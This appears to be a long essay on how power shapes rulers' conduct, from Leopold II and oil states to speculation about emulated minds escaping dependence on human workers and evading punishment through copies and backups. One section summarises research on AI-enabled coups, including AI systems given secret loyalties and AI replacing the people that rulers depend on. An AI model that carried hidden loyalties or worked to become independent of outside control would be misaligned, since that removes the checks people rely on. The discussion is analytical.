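Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State in central Africa. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch with a good deal of influence, and he twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave many more men the vote. In the Congo, his agents forced people to collect rubber, took hostages from villages that fell short, and killed or mutilated many villagers. Nobody had taken a census, but historians' estimates of the dead run into the millions. Pressure from the Belgian parliament and foreign critics forced him to give up the colony.

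Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls Leopold's rule a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled Belgium and the Congo Free State at once. He explains the difference in how Leopold ruled them by the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in office. He and his colleagues define this coalition as part of a larger "selectorate", everyone with some say in choosing the leader.

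A ruler with $100 million to spend who needs only 100 supporters can give each of them $1 million. If he needs a million supporters, the same money comes to $100 each, and he would do better to build railways or schools that they can all use. Leopold needed broad support in Belgium and very little in the Congo. In *Dateline Congo*, Bueno de Mesquita writes that Leopold did what worked best for himself in each place.

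Racism could also explain Leopold's conduct in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita responds by comparing him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese but also looted the territory when he later ruled it with a small coalition. Mobutu's record shows that a ruler doesn't need to be a foreign racist to plunder the Congo. But this comparison, unlike the first, is between two different men, and it doesn't show that Leopold would have treated Europeans the same way if he had owned them.

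Leopold's case shows that one person can be a tolerable ruler under constraint and a monstrous one without it, even at the same time. Anyone who had watched him only in Brussels would have learned little about what he would do in the Congo. The case can't show how common such people are. Leopold is also a good example of a ruthless man who sought power, since he spent years scheming to get a colony and saw it as a source of profit. The case doesn't show that absolute power changed him, either. If it had made him incapable of restraint, he should have behaved worse in Belgium too, but there he mostly kept within limits that other people could enforce.

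Two copies of the same donor could hold roles as different as Leopold's if one worked under a parliament and the other owned a data centre full of emulations that could not leave.

Bueno de Mesquita adds that new autocrats may behave well at first, because they are most likely to lose power in their first year or two. Once they are secure, they can show their "true colors". Testers who put a copy in command for one simulated year might therefore stop just before it felt secure enough to misbehave. If the copy ran 1,000 times faster than real time, they could extend the test by a simulated decade in less than four days.

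### Rulers who die in office

Some rulers stay in power until they die because nobody can remove them. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident after the Second World War. A failing economy can bring down a government, but it rarely determines when a leader dies of these causes, so changes in growth after the deaths are good evidence of the leaders' own effect on the economy. When autocrats died, growth changed by more than chance would explain, especially where no party or legislature had restrained them. There was no clear effect in democracies.

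Growth could rise or fall after a ruler died. China's economy grew much faster in the decades after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but other countries did worse after losing competent autocrats. The study therefore shows that an unchecked ruler's personal qualities matter a great deal, but not that a ruler's death usually brings an improvement. It also measured growth, which is a poor guide to how cruel a ruler was.

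A dictatorship often survives the dictator's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Assassination may be more likely to lead to democracy. In 2009 Jones and Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts and estimated that killing an autocrat made a move to democracy 13 percentage points more likely. An emulated autocrat with backups could survive either kind of death. To remove him, his enemies would have to find every backup or take over the machines.

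A ruler who never had to die might be gentler in some ways. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles in one place and taxes it for life will steal less each year than one who is passing through, because he gains when his victims prosper. Brazil's mayors also stole less when they could be re-elected, but that depended on voters. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have only Olson's reason for restraint, and only while he needed his subjects to produce something.

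The greatest danger is that tyrants will keep power while decent rulers give it up. Suppose each new ruler has a 10 percent chance of being a tyrant. If every ruler dies after twenty years in power, tyrants rule about a tenth of the time, and few tyrannies last longer than forty years. Now suppose rulers can live forever, and decent ones still hand over power after twenty years but tyrants never do. The chance that a tyrant has taken over permanently is 65 percent after ten rulers and 93 percent after twenty-five. For emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans, twenty-five of these twenty-year terms would take six months.

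Keeping the first decent ruler forever would hold the risk at 10 percent. This makes sense if the main problem is that bad people seek power, because each change of ruler gives them another chance. But it is a terrible idea if power corrupts, because the decent ruler would eventually become a tyrant who never dies. The safest term length therefore depends on which explanation is right.

### Telling selection from corruption

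The evidence is strongest that power and immunity lead people to misbehave by giving them the opportunity. Students took more money as soon as they had more power, and diplomats stopped parking illegally when they could lose their plates. The diplomats changed so fast that immunity probably hadn't transformed their values, although people can obey a rule without regaining respect for it. There is decent evidence that some positions attract dishonest people, but the Danish results show that this depends on what the position offers. The evidence that power permanently changes people is the weakest, mainly because hardly any studies have followed people for long enough.

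Choosing good donors would therefore help, especially if the board avoided volunteers and tested copies with real temptations. Relying on donor choice alone would be a mistake, because many people who behave well with a little power behave worse with more.

A better study would begin with several hundred qualified candidates for offices that control real budgets. Researchers would measure their honesty, fill the offices by lottery, and keep testing both winners and losers for twenty years, including after the winners had left office. Former officials should be about as honest as the candidates who lost the lottery if power only provides opportunities for dishonesty, and less honest if it changes people. Researchers could also recruit people who had never wanted office and persuade some of them to serve, to learn how much wanting power matters.

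Emulation would allow a more controlled version of this experiment, though it would require deceiving the subject. Researchers could make two copies of an emulated volunteer, put one in charge of a convincing simulated city for thirty years, and give the other an ordinary job there. At 1,000 times normal speed, this would take eleven days. The former ruler would then take an ordinary job too, and both copies would roll dice in private for money. Repeating this with many volunteers would show whether the former rulers cheated more than the other copies.

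## What happens when the powerful no longer need other people's work

Even a ruler who answers to no court or voter needs people to grow his food, pay his taxes and fight his wars, and they can ask for something in return. But his need protects them only if they can refuse him. Leopold II needed Congolese workers to collect his rubber, but this didn't protect them because his agents could force them to work. Emulation could remove this restraint by replacing the workers the powerful depend on, or by giving them workers who can't refuse.

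### How a ruler's needs turn into rights

Historians of early modern England and France have argued that people began to demand a say in government when kings tried to tax them. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien added in 1985 that kings had to concede most to people with movable wealth, such as merchants, who unlike landowners could hide their wealth or leave with it.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that frightened elites gave angry citizens the vote, instead of paying them to go home, because nobody would believe a promise to keep paying. Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year, of which the elite keeps 60 and the citizens get 40. About once in ten years, the citizens are organised well enough to overthrow the elite. A revolution would permanently reduce the country's income to 70 a year, all of which would go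 to the citizens. The elite could offer them the whole 100 this year, but once the crowds had gone home it would go back to keeping 60. Over ten years, the citizens would get 100 + 9 × 40 = 460 by accepting the bribe and 10 × 70 = 700 by revolting. The vote is a better offer because it lets citizens set taxes even in years when they are not organised enough to revolt. If it gets them at least 70 a year, they have no reason to revolt.

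The elite can also use force. If repressing the citizens costs everyone a fraction c of their income, the elite ends up with 60(1 − c), compared with 30 under democracy. It therefore prefers force whenever c is below one half.

In practice c, the cost of using force, is high partly because soldiers are citizens too and may refuse to shoot. Citizens can also strike, which hurts the elite even without violence. If copied minds or machines did the work and the policing, c would be low and strikes would not hurt the elite. The elite would then have no selfish reason to offer the vote and some reason to take it back.

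### Countries that live on oil

No country has replaced its workers yet, but in some countries the government gets most of its money from oil, which takes few people to produce. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Oil sales have at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours. If rulers share power because they need their citizens' work and taxes, we would expect these governments to share less power.

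In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the score five years earlier. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would score 1.5 points lower because of its oil. The estimated effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

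Exports of metals and other minerals had much the same effect as oil, but exports of food and other farm goods didn't. This fits the theory well, because farming employs far more people per dollar of exports and most of the money goes to private sellers instead of the government.

The evidence that taxes explain oil's effect on democracy is weaker. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales did tend to be more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. Rulers can also spend oil money on patronage and weapons, so not depending on taxpayers is probably one cause among several.

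Oil countries may also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. The Gulf monarchies might have been monarchies without it. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to hold democracy back. They concluded that only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered politically.

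Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as countries without it. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking the oil profits, most of which had gone to a few foreign companies until governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it in the 1970s. They also object that Haber and Menaldo drew conclusions from resource-rich countries alone. Most of those countries did become more democratic, but by less than other countries did.

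The timing is good evidence for the theory, since many of these countries had been exporting oil for decades, and their politics diverged from other countries' only when their rulers could fund their governments with the revenue. But after 1980, dictatorships also fell across Latin America and eastern Europe for reasons that had little to do with oil. Many of the largest producers are in other regions, so this may explain some of the divergence. Ross was also defending his own earlier finding.

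The best-supported claim now is the narrower one that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2013) reached this conclusion in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research. That doesn't mean oil destroys existing democracies. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it still is one. This suggests that rights can outlast the need that produced them, though Norway is a weak test because its people still work and pay taxes.

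Some rulers who don't need their subjects' work still look after them. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil spend on welfare when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a serious rebellion. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' work would lose this motive for looking after them too if his police could stop any revolt.

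### From oil wells to automated workers

Even the richest oil ruler has to hire human soldiers and clerks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could end that need as well. States have depended on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI might eventually fill all three roles. Companies also need people as customers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy. But most consumers earn their money by working, so if AI took their jobs, they would also lose much of their influence as customers.

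This can happen without anyone planning it. Each company or government replaces people because its rivals are doing so, and those that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state tried to make up for this by taxing the automated companies and sharing out the proceeds, citizens would rely on it for their income just when it no longer needed them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route, in which AI systems loyal to one person could replace the many helpers that seizing a country has always required. Davidson and his co-authors also fear that developers could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, or that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI.

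These are forecasts, and the slower version depends on automation replacing nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did a tenth of the essential jobs, those people could bargain very hard.

Emulated workers would end a ruler's need for biological workers, just as AI would. But unlike AI, emulations are people, who can hate their orders, pity their victims and stop working. A ruler who replaces his human police with ordinary emulations still needs the new officers' cooperation, unless they form a superorganism that shares his aims.

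The bargaining power of emulated workers would depend on who holds their saved states. A strike by human pilots works because it takes years to train new ones. An airline that held its emulated pilots' saved states from before a dispute could start replacements within minutes, and they would know nothing about it. The airline would still need pilots, but it could replace any of them so easily that threatening to quit would give them almost no leverage. Pilots who controlled their own saved states would be in a far better position. Human strikers eventually run out of money, but these pilots could pause themselves, pay only for storage, and wait for the airline to give in.

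### Wages that only cover the rent

Free emulations would also compete with their own copies, so Shulman, following Hanson, expects their wages to fall until they barely cover the rent of a computer. In an invented example, an emulation earns $50 an hour at first, its computer rents for $1 an hour, and every doubling of the population cuts wages by 20 percent and raises rents by 10 percent. Wages and rents then meet at about $3.20 after a little over twelve doublings, which would take about a year if the population doubled every month. Easy copying would close almost any other gap quickly too. A country could limit copying by law, though Shulman warns that less strict countries might then outgrow it.

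An emulation in this position has no income left to save. If a newcomer is 5 percent more productive, it can offer 5 percent more rent for the same computer, and the current tenant can't match the offer. Because an emulation depends on its customers and landlord, it has a strong reason to treat them honestly, or at least to seem honest, but no such reason to be considerate to anyone else. Those customers and landlords may also be emulations, so this arrangement would do little to protect biological people unless they owned the computers.

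The landlord doesn't depend on the tenant in the same way, because another would move in at once. If a government taxed the $3.20, emulations could no longer pay their rent, so landlords would have to lower it or leave their computers empty. The tax would therefore fall on the computers' owners. A country could have a billion hard-working emulations but depend on only a few thousand computer owners for the tax they pay. Its government might then have as little need to please the emulations as an oil state has to please its citizens.

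### Who keeps the machines running

A lineage that owns its computers still has to power and repair them, and the first emulations could do almost none of this themselves. The tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 processors behind one early emulation would draw up to 700 watts each, or 7 to 28 megawatts in all, about as much as 6,000 to 23,000 American homes. Anyone who could cut the power cable could stop the emulation, because a data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for only a day or two.

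The hardware also breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults, most of them in the hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but people still have to replace dead parts. Making new chips without outside help would be even harder, because chip factories rely on thousands of suppliers, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

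Later emulations might do all of this themselves. They could already do the engineering and would mainly lack hands, which robots could provide. They could also stockpile chips. If 5 percent of a lineage's chips failed each year and it had stored half as many spares as it used, it could run for ten years without a factory, provided that it also had its own power station. At 1,000 times human speed, that is ten thousand years of experience.

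### Which emulations would escape

Most emulations would never stop needing other people. An emulation that someone else owns depends on its owner, and a free emulation that lives on its wages would still depend on a landlord, even if that landlord were also an emulation. The minds most likely to become independent are those that own the machines, and the first to do so might well be a biological human. A president who held the saved states of enough obedient soldiers and officials could govern without his citizens' help while every emulation in the country still relied on human electricians.

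A rich lineage of emulated minds could stop needing other people's work once its own robots ran its power stations, repaired its computers and made its chips. Chip-making would probably come last. Nobody can predict when this would happen, but outsiders could watch for it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to human labour, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century, and measuring AI's share separately. That would help, but the warning might come late. In a simple model they present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every job, so good wages don't prove that people will still be needed a few years later.

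A more informative measure would be how long a lineage could keep running if everyone outside it stopped working for it. Inspectors could estimate this from its power supply, its stock of spare parts and the jobs that still require an outsider. The first emulations would last a day or two. If the estimate for some lineage rose from days to decades, outsiders could no longer restrain it by refusing to work, even if it still paid its human staff well and had not yet changed how it treated anyone.

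## Punishing minds that have backups and copies

Outsiders who can't restrain a lineage by refusing to work for it may still be able to punish it. The theory of deterrence goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker put it into mathematical form in 1968. Let G be what a thief would gain from a crime, p the probability that a court punishes him, and S how bad the punishment would be for him. The threat should deter him if p × S is greater than G. If G is 10, S is 100 and p is 0.2, the expected punishment is 20, which is more than the gain, so a calculating thief doesn't steal.

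According to this rule, a 50 percent chance of losing 40 should deter him exactly as well as a 20 percent chance of losing 100. Durlauf and Nagin compare certainty with severity this way, holding their product constant. In practice, making punishment more likely seems to work better than making it harsher.

### The chance of getting caught

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that people respond much more to the risk of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Florida's courts punish offenders much more heavily once they turn 18, but offending hardly changes at that age. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of longer federal sentences for felons who used guns had no apparent effect. California threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of similar people with one such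 conviction, but the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

Short sentences can deter well if they are nearly certain. In a randomised trial, people who had not paid their court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent spell in jail. Nagin infers that the first part of a sentence accounts for most of its deterrent effect, and that adding years to an already long sentence deters little more. He also stresses that even certain punishment won't deter people unless it is unpleasant.

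Other reviews broadly agree. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to good, lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the certainty of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is less sure that speed deters, because someone facing prison might reasonably prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

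A 2005 Danish law allowed an unusually direct measurement of how the certainty of being caught affects crime. It let the police record the DNA of anyone they charged with a crime that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged people added to the DNA register rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compare people charged before and after this jump. They estimate that registration reduced reoffending within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent.

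Registration also makes reoffenders easier to catch, which hides some of the deterrent effect. Anker and colleagues therefore looked separately at charges filed too soon after a crime for a DNA match to have helped. They estimate that over three years, each 1 percent increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by 2.7 percent.

A DNA profile identifies one person, unless that person has an identical twin. Copies of an emulation would pose the same problem, so a register like a DNA database might show which lineage the offender belonged to but not which copy committed the crime.

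Police also prevent crime by locking up people who would otherwise offend again. Mastrobuoni (2015), in *Police Disruption and Performance*, tried to separate this incapacitation from deterrence in Milan. Two police forces patrol different parts of the city and swap areas at the end of each shift. When patrol cars were scarce, crews had to drive to headquarters to hand them over, which took about half an hour. Robberies of shops and other businesses during shift changes were 30 percent less likely to lead to an arrest. Robbers don't seem to have noticed, since they were no more likely to choose distant targets at those times. More than a third of them kept robbing until police arrested them.

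From these figures, Mastrobuoni estimates that two thirds of the patrols' effect on robbery came from incapacitation and one third from deterrence. His calculation, which he calls back-of-the-envelope, assumes that arrested robbers are jailed immediately and for a long time. Nagin thinks the police prevent crime mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence deters offenders. Both could be right, because an officer outside a bank is much easier to notice than a small change in the number of passing patrol cars. If Milan is at all typical of mobile patrols, much ordinary crime control works because a robber in a cell can't also be on the street.

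### When a copy takes the punishment

An emulation could stay at home and send a copy to commit the crime. Let w be the weight it gives to the copy's suffering, from 0 (it doesn't mind at all) to 1 (it minds as much as if it were suffering itself). Let L be whatever the rest of the lineage loses if the police catch the copy, such as a fine. The threat of punishment should deter the emulation if p(wS + L) is greater than G.

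The table applies this rule to a crime that would gain 10 and a punishment that would cost the punished mind 100.

| Situation | p | w | L | Expected cost | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person acts alone | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| An emulation sends a copy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Capture of the copy is certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | No, it only breaks even |
| The lineage also pays 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | No, it only breaks even |
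| The lineage also pays 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 | 12 | Yes |

Certain capture deters less here than it usually does. Even if the police caught the copy every time, the sender would only break even, because it hardly minds what happens to the copy. To make the crime unprofitable, the court has to take more than 40 from the lineage.

An emulation can have a low w without being unusually callous. Suppose it plans to fork into ten copies. One will commit a crime that brings each copy 10, and the other nine will stay at home. If the emulation thinks it is equally likely to become any of the ten, it faces a one in ten chance of being the copy at risk, so w is 0.1. With a thousand copies, w would be 0.001.

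Human criminals already get other people to commit crimes for them. A gang leader who sends a teenager to sell drugs may not care much about the teenager's sentence, and courts can punish the leader too if a prosecutor proves he gave the order. Emulation would mainly make willing helpers easier to find, because a new copy of the criminal would already agree with the plan.

The copy chosen to steal might not agree for long, because once the copies separate, it faces prison for the benefit of the other nine. It could keep the money, refuse to go, or inform on the others in exchange for a lighter sentence. It would be a good informer because it knows everything the sender knew when they forked. A lineage copied from an ordinary selfish person would therefore have trouble using its own members as disposable thieves.

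Shulman gives a reason why such lineages might not stay selfish towards one another. Suppose an emulation cares only about its own future selves and is about to fork into two. Because it cares equally about both, it would like each to care about the other as much as about itself, so it has a reason to train itself to feel that way before it forks. The copies could then trust one another to cooperate in crimes as well as in honest work.

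But devotion can also raise w. A lineage that loved its members might accept the deletion of a copy but find it unbearable that one was miserable in prison. That would make the threat of prison more effective, but it would also tempt a cruel government to mistreat a captured copy to control the others.

### Deletion when there is a backup

Death is the heaviest punishment that people can impose on one another, whether by law or by private violence. Backups weaken this punishment for an emulation that regards the restored copy as itself. If the emulation runs at human speed and saves itself every night, deletion would erase at most a day of its experience. At 1,000 times human speed, it could lose up to 2.7 years of experience between nightly saves, and it would have to save itself about every minute and a half to limit the loss to one day.

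If backups made execution ineffective, the law might not lose much deterrence. In 2012 a committee of the American National Research Council, chaired by Nagin, concluded that decades of research had not shown whether the death penalty deters murder better than long imprisonment does. But backups would also weaken the threat of private retaliation, which can restrain violent people even where there are no courts.

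Players of online games have some experience of life without death. *Gaius in Cyberspace III*, an article from Cambridge University's law society (CULS), observes that the rules of these games serve less to protect the body than to prevent inconvenience. Killing a character is a nuisance, and the real offence is spoiling the player's game, for example by sending a character back to its starting position or stealing its possessions. The Duchy, a community of players, devised alternative penalties because its members could neither die nor feel pain.

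An emulation court could turn that kind of inconvenience into a punishment. It could delete the offender along with every state saved in the last ten years, so that the lineage could restore only a mind without the skills and friendships gained in that time. It could also pause an offender, which causes no suffering. If the offender's competitors ran at 1,000 times human speed, a one-year pause would leave it 1,000 years of experience behind them. Slowing an offender down would have a similar but milder effect.

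A ban on making new copies might hurt even more. In a population that doubled every month, a lineage that could not copy itself for six months would shrink to a sixty-fourth of its former size relative to the rest. Courts could also fine a rich lineage by taking some of its computers. But they could collect little from an emulation whose wages barely covered its rent, and a fine that left it unable to pay the rent would amount to suspension.

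An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would suffer through a ten-year prison sentence in less than four calendar days, and the public would be protected from it only for those days. A court would therefore have to set the sentence in calendar time if its aim is to protect the public, or in experienced time if its aim is to limit suffering.

The same technology would allow enormous punishments. The New Atlantis reports, with disgust, the philosopher Rebecca Roache's discussion of whether longer lifespans or altered minds could make the worst criminals experience more punishment. A court could make a fast emulation experience a century in prison in 37 days. Nagin's evidence suggests that this threat would deter hardly anyone who wouldn't be deterred by a much shorter sentence, so deterrence is not a good reason to impose such a punishment.

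### Finding every copy

Jailing an ordinary robber stops his next robbery, but if the police jail one copy of an emulated robber, the other copies can start another from a saved state within minutes. To incapacitate the robber, the police have to find all the copies and all the backups.

Suppose the police have a 90 percent chance of finding each of 20 copies, and the searches are independent. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one. The searches might not be independent, since a captured copy could reveal where the others were. But hidden backups are harder to find than working copies, because they don't have to do anything that would give them away.

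Imprisonment would also prevent less crime if offenders could avoid ageing. Nagin calls ageing nature's best cure for crime, and cites an American government study in which released prisoners aged 40 or over were 56 percent less likely to be rearrested for violence within three years than those aged 24 or under. A lineage could keep restarting its robber from a state saved at 22, so he would never grow out of robbery. Erasing a copy's memory of prison would matter less because, according to Nagin, people who serve time are no less likely to offend again than people who receive other sentences, and may be slightly more likely to.

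Police would be more likely to succeed in enforcing the law if they controlled the computers. A saved state can't hurt anyone until someone runs it, and there may be far fewer large data centres than minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run such minds, including private machines. Inspectors could protect privacy by forgetting what they saw, like Shulman's treaty monitors. In *Rules*, Hanson suggests a short-lived copy of a police officer that would report only whether it had found a crime and then end.

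Police who guarded the main data centres and copying services would be more like Nagin's sentinels, and might stop crimes before anyone had to decide which copy to punish. Human crime is concentrated in a few places, such as the 3 percent of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis that produced half of all calls to the police. When the police there doubled their patrols at such places in a randomised experiment, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. But whoever controlled the guards at data centres could also shut down a political opponent, and emulations on small hidden computers would remain a problem if they ever became cheap to run.

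### Who is guilty after a fork

The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2015) imagines a robot that does something bad. Its owners then move its program into a new body and put a well-behaved program into the old one. It would be absurd to punish the old body, so responsibility seems to follow the program. But the owners could load the same program into any number of bodies, and it seems strange that all of them should deserve punishment for what one robot did. Conscious Entities argues from this that robots lack personal identity and therefore can't be moral agents.

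That conclusion is hard to accept for emulations of people. A murderer who had himself scanned the day after the killing would not become innocent by gaining a second body. The law has never had to deal with offenders who divide, and different kinds of division call for different answers.

If an emulation commits a crime and then forks, each copy remembers planning and committing it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that two copies may be more alike than one person at widely separated ages. It is therefore reasonable to hold both copies responsible. If a court divided a ten-year sentence between copies, a thief could fork into ten and each would serve only a year. Courts needn't divide the sentence, just as they don't when two burglars rob a house together. The copies could share the compensation owed to the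 victim, however, because the victim should recover the losses only once.

This answer is harder to accept when there are many copies. A clerk who once embezzled might make a thousand copies of herself for honest work before anyone noticed the theft. Giving every copy a full sentence seems far too harsh, even though each one remembers committing the crime. A court could reasonably suspend most of the sentences if the copies posed no further danger and the clerk and her copies gave back what they had gained from the theft.

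If a mind is copied before one of the copies commits a crime, the other copy is innocent unless it helped. In 2009 a Malaysian judge acquitted identical twins of a drug offence that carried the death penalty, because the prosecution could not prove which brother the drugs belonged to. A thousand identical copies would make such cases common, unless computers kept reliable records of which copy did what.

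An emulation might also decide to commit a robbery, copy itself, and send one copy to carry it out. In most legal systems, a private intention is not a crime, but an agreement between two people to commit one can be a conspiracy. These two copies never had to agree, because they were one mind when they made the decision. If the law required an explicit agreement, the copy that stayed at home could keep the proceeds without risk. It would be better to treat that copy as an accomplice if it knowingly kept the money, or could easily have stopped the robbery and didn't.

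The hardest case is an offender who deletes himself and restarts from a backup made before the crime. The restored mind has no memory of the crime and may never have thought of committing it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person is responsible only for what he can be conscious of having done. Courts could not tell real forgetting from pretence, and he thought this was the only reason they punished people for drunken crimes they no longer remembered. Investigators might be able to confirm that an emulation has no memory of the crime, in which case Locke's principle would protect the restored mind.

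Most modern courts are stricter than Locke and don't accept memory loss as an excuse. But the restored emulation has a better excuse than a drunk who committed a crime and then forgot it, because it was saved before the crime. Punishing it would be harsh if the crime was impulsive. If the lineage had planned both the crime and the restoration, the restored mind would normally remember the plan, unless the lineage had used a copy saved before the planning began. Whatever a court decided about guilt, it could at least confiscate the gain, since otherwise any emulation could save itself, steal, delete the version that stole, and keep the money after being restored.

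### Archived minds as witnesses

Backups could also make guilt easier to prove. *Rules* suggests courts could use a copy archived just before an important event to learn what the defendant knew and intended. Suppose an emulated engineer approved a bridge that later collapsed, and she claims she never saw the report about its cracks. A court could start the copy she saved on the morning of the approval and ask it about the cracks. Even shallow mind-reading might help show whether the copy was lying. If someone had erased the engineer, the court could question her closest surviving copies.

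This evidence would be relevant to intent, which human courts struggle to establish, and it might also make conviction more likely. If the Danish estimate applied to emulations, raising the chance of detection from 20 to 22 percent would reduce crime by roughly a quarter. That is a large extrapolation from Danish offenders who knew that the police had their DNA, but it suggests that better evidence could partly compensate for backups making punishment less severe.

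Courts would have to be careful about what they asked an archived copy. The archived engineer can say what she knew that morning, but not what she read in the afternoon. A prosecutor might restart her a thousand times, offer each copy a bribe, and find that 700 accepted it. This would show that she was easily tempted, but it wouldn't prove that she took a bribe on the day in question, because an innocent engineer with the same weakness would produce the same result.

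Courts would also have to decide whether the archived copy may refuse to answer. It hasn't committed the crime, but its words could convict someone who was the same person a few hours earlier. If courts could force it to talk, the right to remain silent would mean very little, but letting it refuse would give guilty lineages a good deal of protection. Guilty lineages would also destroy their archives unless the law required them to deposit saved states with someone else, and whoever held those states would be able to interrogate anyone.

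### Making the lineage pay

When the threat to a single copy is too weak, deterrence has to come mostly from L. Societies without strong police have often made groups answer for their members. In medieval England, a system called frankpledge placed most men in groups of about ten. If one of them committed a crime and the others failed to bring him to court, the whole group paid a fine. This was useful to a king with few officers, because a man's neighbours usually knew where he was.

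Boston used a modern version against its violent youth gangs in the 1990s. Under Operation Ceasefire, the police called gang members together and warned them that if any of them committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang, including prosecutions for unrelated drug dealing. Other cities copied the approach. Nagin reports that early claims of very large effects were followed by more modest estimates, and that it is hard to tell which part of such a programme works.

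Companies are a closer model for lineages. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) note that courts can convict a company when its faulty procedures cause serious harm, even if nobody can trace the harm to one guilty employee. They ask whether the law could treat an autonomous AI the same way. They conclude that punishing it would be coherent and might deter others, but would not be worth the drawbacks and the radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, and perhaps wider civil liability.

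One of the main objections to punishing AI is that a machine may be incapable of a guilty mind. This objection doesn't apply to emulations, because an accurate copy of a person can have as guilty a mind as anyone. But the civil liability that Abbott and Sarch prefer still suits lineages well. A court could imprison the guilty copy and order the lineage to pay damages, without declaring a thousand other copies criminals. If those thousand copies split damages of 50 equally, each would lose 0.05.

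Even a small payment is unjust to a copy that could not have prevented the crime. A copy that forked an hour before the theft and shares a bank account with the thief has little reason to object, but one that has lived apart for two centuries of subjective time may have no more influence over the thief than a stranger does. Liability should therefore depend on whether a copy shared in the profits or could have supervised the offender, not on common descent alone. Lineages would also need a defence if someone had stolen a saved state and used it to commit the crime.

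Group liability can also backfire by giving members a reason to hide one another's crimes. In the earlier example, a payment of 50 was enough to deter theft because the expected cost was 12 and the gain was 10. If the other copies covered for the thief and the probability of punishment fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected cost would be only 6. The English system dealt with this by sparing a group that handed over the offender. A court could do the same for lineages, whose members would find it easier than the police to identify a thief who thinks exactly as they do.

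A lineage that offends repeatedly would at least find it hard to escape detection by luck. If it sends out 20 thieves and the police have a 20 percent chance of catching each one, they have almost a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. That near certainty is the kind of threat that deters people best.

Members of a superorganism might not mind prison or deletion. With w at 0, the lineage in the example would have to lose more than 50. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that courts would have to aim sanctions at the group's goals, or at whoever created its members. If the group existed to spread a religion, for example, a court might close its temples. They also warn that such a group could spread across several countries and survive anything a single state did to it. If its property was somewhere the court couldn't reach, its losses would stay below 50.

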